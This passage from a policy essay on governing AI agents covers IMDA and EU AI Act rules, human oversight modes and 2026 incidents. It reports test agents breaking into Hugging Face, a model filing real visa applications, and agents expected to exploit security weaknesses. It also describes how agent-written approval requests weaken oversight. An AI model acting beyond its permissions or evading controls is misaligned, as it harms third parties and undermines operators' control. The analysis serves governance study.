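- **It takes many actions for each instruction.** The manager makes one request. The agent might take 60 steps, searching, comparing offers, opening an account, filling in forms and paying. IMDA warns that an agent is less predictable when it plans its own steps than when it follows a set procedure.
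- **It can use accounts and tools.** A loan program produces a score, but this agent can spend money. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it has permission to do, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. An agent with little autonomy can still do damage with a payment card, while a highly autonomous one that can only read public web pages can do much less.
- **It deals with other agents.** The shop might use an agent to sell. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and the others order too much or too little stock as a result. Each of the others may have worked properly on the data it received.
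- **Responsibility is unclear.** One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the payment tool, and the office decided to use it.

Ordinary login systems make it harder to trace who is responsible for an agent's actions, because they are usually built for one person per account, with fixed permissions. An agent may act for several people whose permissions differ, or start other agents to do part of the work. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tying it to a person or department, and never allowing a user to give an agent more authority than the user has. NIST is working on the same problem, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out design principles.

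### An unwanted purchase

The agent buys a coffee machine for €280, which is within the manager's limit. But that price depends on a two-year contract for coffee capsules at €35 a month, so the office will pay €1,120 in total. A consumer in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but a business has no such general right.

Human oversight was part of the first of the AI HLEG's seven requirements. The group described three ways to provide it:

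- human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes
- human-on-the-loop: a person can intervene during the design, and monitors the system while it runs
- human-in-command: a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it

If the manager had to approve all 60 steps at 20 seconds each, the approvals would take 20 minutes, and the manager might as well buy the machine without an agent. The AI HLEG recognised this general problem when it wrote that intervention in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. IMDA's solution is to require approval only at important points, including payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

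This would prevent many bad purchases, but perhaps not this one. The agent sends the request "Pay €280 for a coffee machine?" and the manager approves it. But the agent had already made the mistake of choosing an offer with a contract attached, and the request didn't mention the contract. IMDA advises companies to keep such requests short and clear because people can't make sense of long logs. That is sensible, but a short request leaves more out, and if the agent writes it, the manager depends on the same agent whose judgement needs checking. The manager may also have approved 50 harmless purchases already and come to trust the system too much. IMDA calls this tendency "automation bias" and recommends training people to recognise common failures and auditing whether their approvals are still effective.

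On-the-loop monitoring helps more with later purchases than with this one. The agent's records would show the contract, and an automatic alert might flag a recurring charge. But the agent can finish the purchase in two minutes, and if the manager reads the alert the next morning, the office is already bound by the contract.

Being in command helps most here, because the manager can restrict the agent before it starts. A prepaid card with €300 on it limits what the agent can spend immediately, but the agent could still agree to a contract that leaves the office owing money after the card runs out. A rule against subscriptions would have prevented the problem, but the manager would have had to think of it in advance.

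None of the three settles who should pay. The AI HLEG's separate requirement on accountability included redress, but it did not divide the cost between the office, the agent's supplier, the model's developer and the shop. IMDA holds that the organisation using the agent remains accountable, and advises it to settle the rest in its contracts with suppliers. A large company can negotiate those terms, but a small office will usually have to accept what the supplier offers.

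A new employee might have signed the same contract, and companies manage that risk without special rules. They limit what junior staff can sign, and the law already covers people who act for others. These safeguards are largely enough when an agent's mistake involves a single coffee machine. But an employee can explain an expensive mistake and will probably remember it, while a supplier can sell the same faulty agent to thousands of offices at once.

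### How far the EU AI Act covers agents

The EU's legislators did not write separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition, but that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are wide enough to include agents. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that agents came "mainly" under the general-purpose rules (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

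For the coffee machine, this gives uneven protection:

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Effect on the office's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2025 | Relevant only if the agent manipulates or exploits someone in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Fall on the model's developer, if the model is among the most capable |
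| Transparency | August 2026 | People who deal with the agent should be able to tell that it is AI |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain products | Probably none, because buying office equipment is not a high-risk use |

The Act's own human oversight requirement would therefore probably not apply to this purchase. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, much more than by the number of steps they take or the accounts they can reach. If the office used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent could come under the high-risk rules, and the office might then take on duties that normally belong to the supplier.

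Autonomy matters more in the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, officials can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to classify it as having systemic risk. Developers of such models must also consider agentic use when they assess risks. These rules cover the agents most likely to cause a catastrophe, but they do little to protect an office whose agent runs on a cheaper model.

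Officials call their views on agents "only preliminary" and have sought outside help with testing agents' safety and security. Their caution is reasonable, since courts and companies still have little experience applying the Act to agents. For now, a company that asks which duties apply to its agent gets only a provisional answer.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google later disclosed similar incidents. These incidents happened during testing, so guidance written for companies that buy finished agents did not address them. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) argues that the break-in exposed deep flaws in the leading labs' security practices and in how governments oversee AI.

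AI agents had attacked another company without instructions, but California officials said the incident did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, a company must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. This is probably the best illustration so far of why agentic and catastrophic risk need separate treatment, because the law was written partly with such agents in mind and still did not require a report when the harm was small.

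OpenAI notified the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. GovAI adds that the EU's system doesn't require an independent investigation. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that EU officials maintained they already had the powers they needed. Legal experts questioned how far those powers reached.

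A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems rather than damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Such laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a break-in nobody ordered.

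A much less harmful incident led more directly to federal action. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real one online. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a new White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

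The day after that appointment, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. The document uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI", a change President Trump had ordered departments to make in September (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Its "SI agents" are therefore ordinary AI agents.

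Their most useful contribution is to define a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It need not involve hacking, and the agencies give unauthorised payments as one example. It could count as a control incident if the office's agent found a way round its spending limit. Overspending on hidden instructions from a fraudulent website would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. The capsule contract is harder to classify because the agent kept to the stated limit, but the definition also covers "implicit" policies, and the manager presumably didn't want a two-year contract.

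Counts of incidents mean little without a shared definition of an incident. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey mentions one account that the leading labs have had tens of thousands of incidents. The two figures cover different companies, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what people count.

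The practices remain voluntary, even though the task force used the word "must". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies were still deciding what to report, when and how.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under two areas of state law that are far older than AI agents: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares.

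In the first claim, which is mainly about honesty, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. The nuisance claim is closer to the control problem. The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. If a court accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for a dangerous test even where no AI law covers it.

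The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer. Bonta's other requests matter more. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations.

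OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have disclosed similar incidents, which may support OpenAI's objection but doesn't show whether its public statements were accurate. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Companies that expect such lawsuits have reason to improve their safeguards, but also to keep fewer written records.

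The case is only weeks old and has not yet produced a rule for anyone else. So far, the July incident and those disclosed after it have changed what policy addresses more than how binding it is. Singapore and NIST had begun addressing agents months earlier, mostly how to use them safely at work. Since July, officials have paid far more attention to how developers contain agents during tests and whom they tell when containment fails.

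### What returned from the IEEE's chapter

The IEEE's committee on AGI had covered much of this in 2016, in the chapter that never reached the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Several of its recommendations now have close counterparts:

| IEEE committee, 2016 | Closest counterpart in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environments for testing unsafe systems | The US agencies recommend single-use test systems and strict limits on network access | Much more specific |
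| Systems whose reasoning operators can understand | IMDA recommends records of agents' actions, identities for agents and constant monitoring | More about what an agent did than why |
| Systems that fail gracefully | IMDA recommends gradual introduction and procedures for taking agents offline | Much of the work falls to the company using the agent |
| Systems that accept correction and shutdown | The US agencies recommend ways to block, contain or stop agents quickly | People impose the stop, whether or not the agent would accept it |
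| Review boards of impartial experts | The US agencies recommend working with outside auditors and evaluators | The IEEE's boards would have joined a project from the start |
| "Safe by design" | General guardrails, but little about an agent's incentives | Restrictions have become the main defence |

The last row shows the largest change. The IEEE's committee had wanted restrictions only as a backup, whereas the American agencies advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit" security weaknesses, and to build controls that still work when this happens.

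The agencies probably chose the more practical course. Developers can already cut off a test system's internet access, but nobody can yet reliably build a very capable agent that has no reason to get around its limits. NIST has continued in the same direction with a draft guide to attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, released in November and open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The first-wave committees had also written most about problems that engineers already knew how to work on.

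There is no evidence that the newer drafters had read the IEEE's chapter. IMDA credits Singapore's cybersecurity agency, the World Economic Forum and several companies, while the American agencies built on existing cybersecurity guidance. Anyone who has to manage a system that acts by itself is likely to think of testing it in isolation, monitoring it and being able to stop it. The IEEE committee reached these ideas in 2016 by thinking about superintelligence. By 2026, people were already using such software to pay bills, so drafters could reach the same ideas by looking at how it worked.
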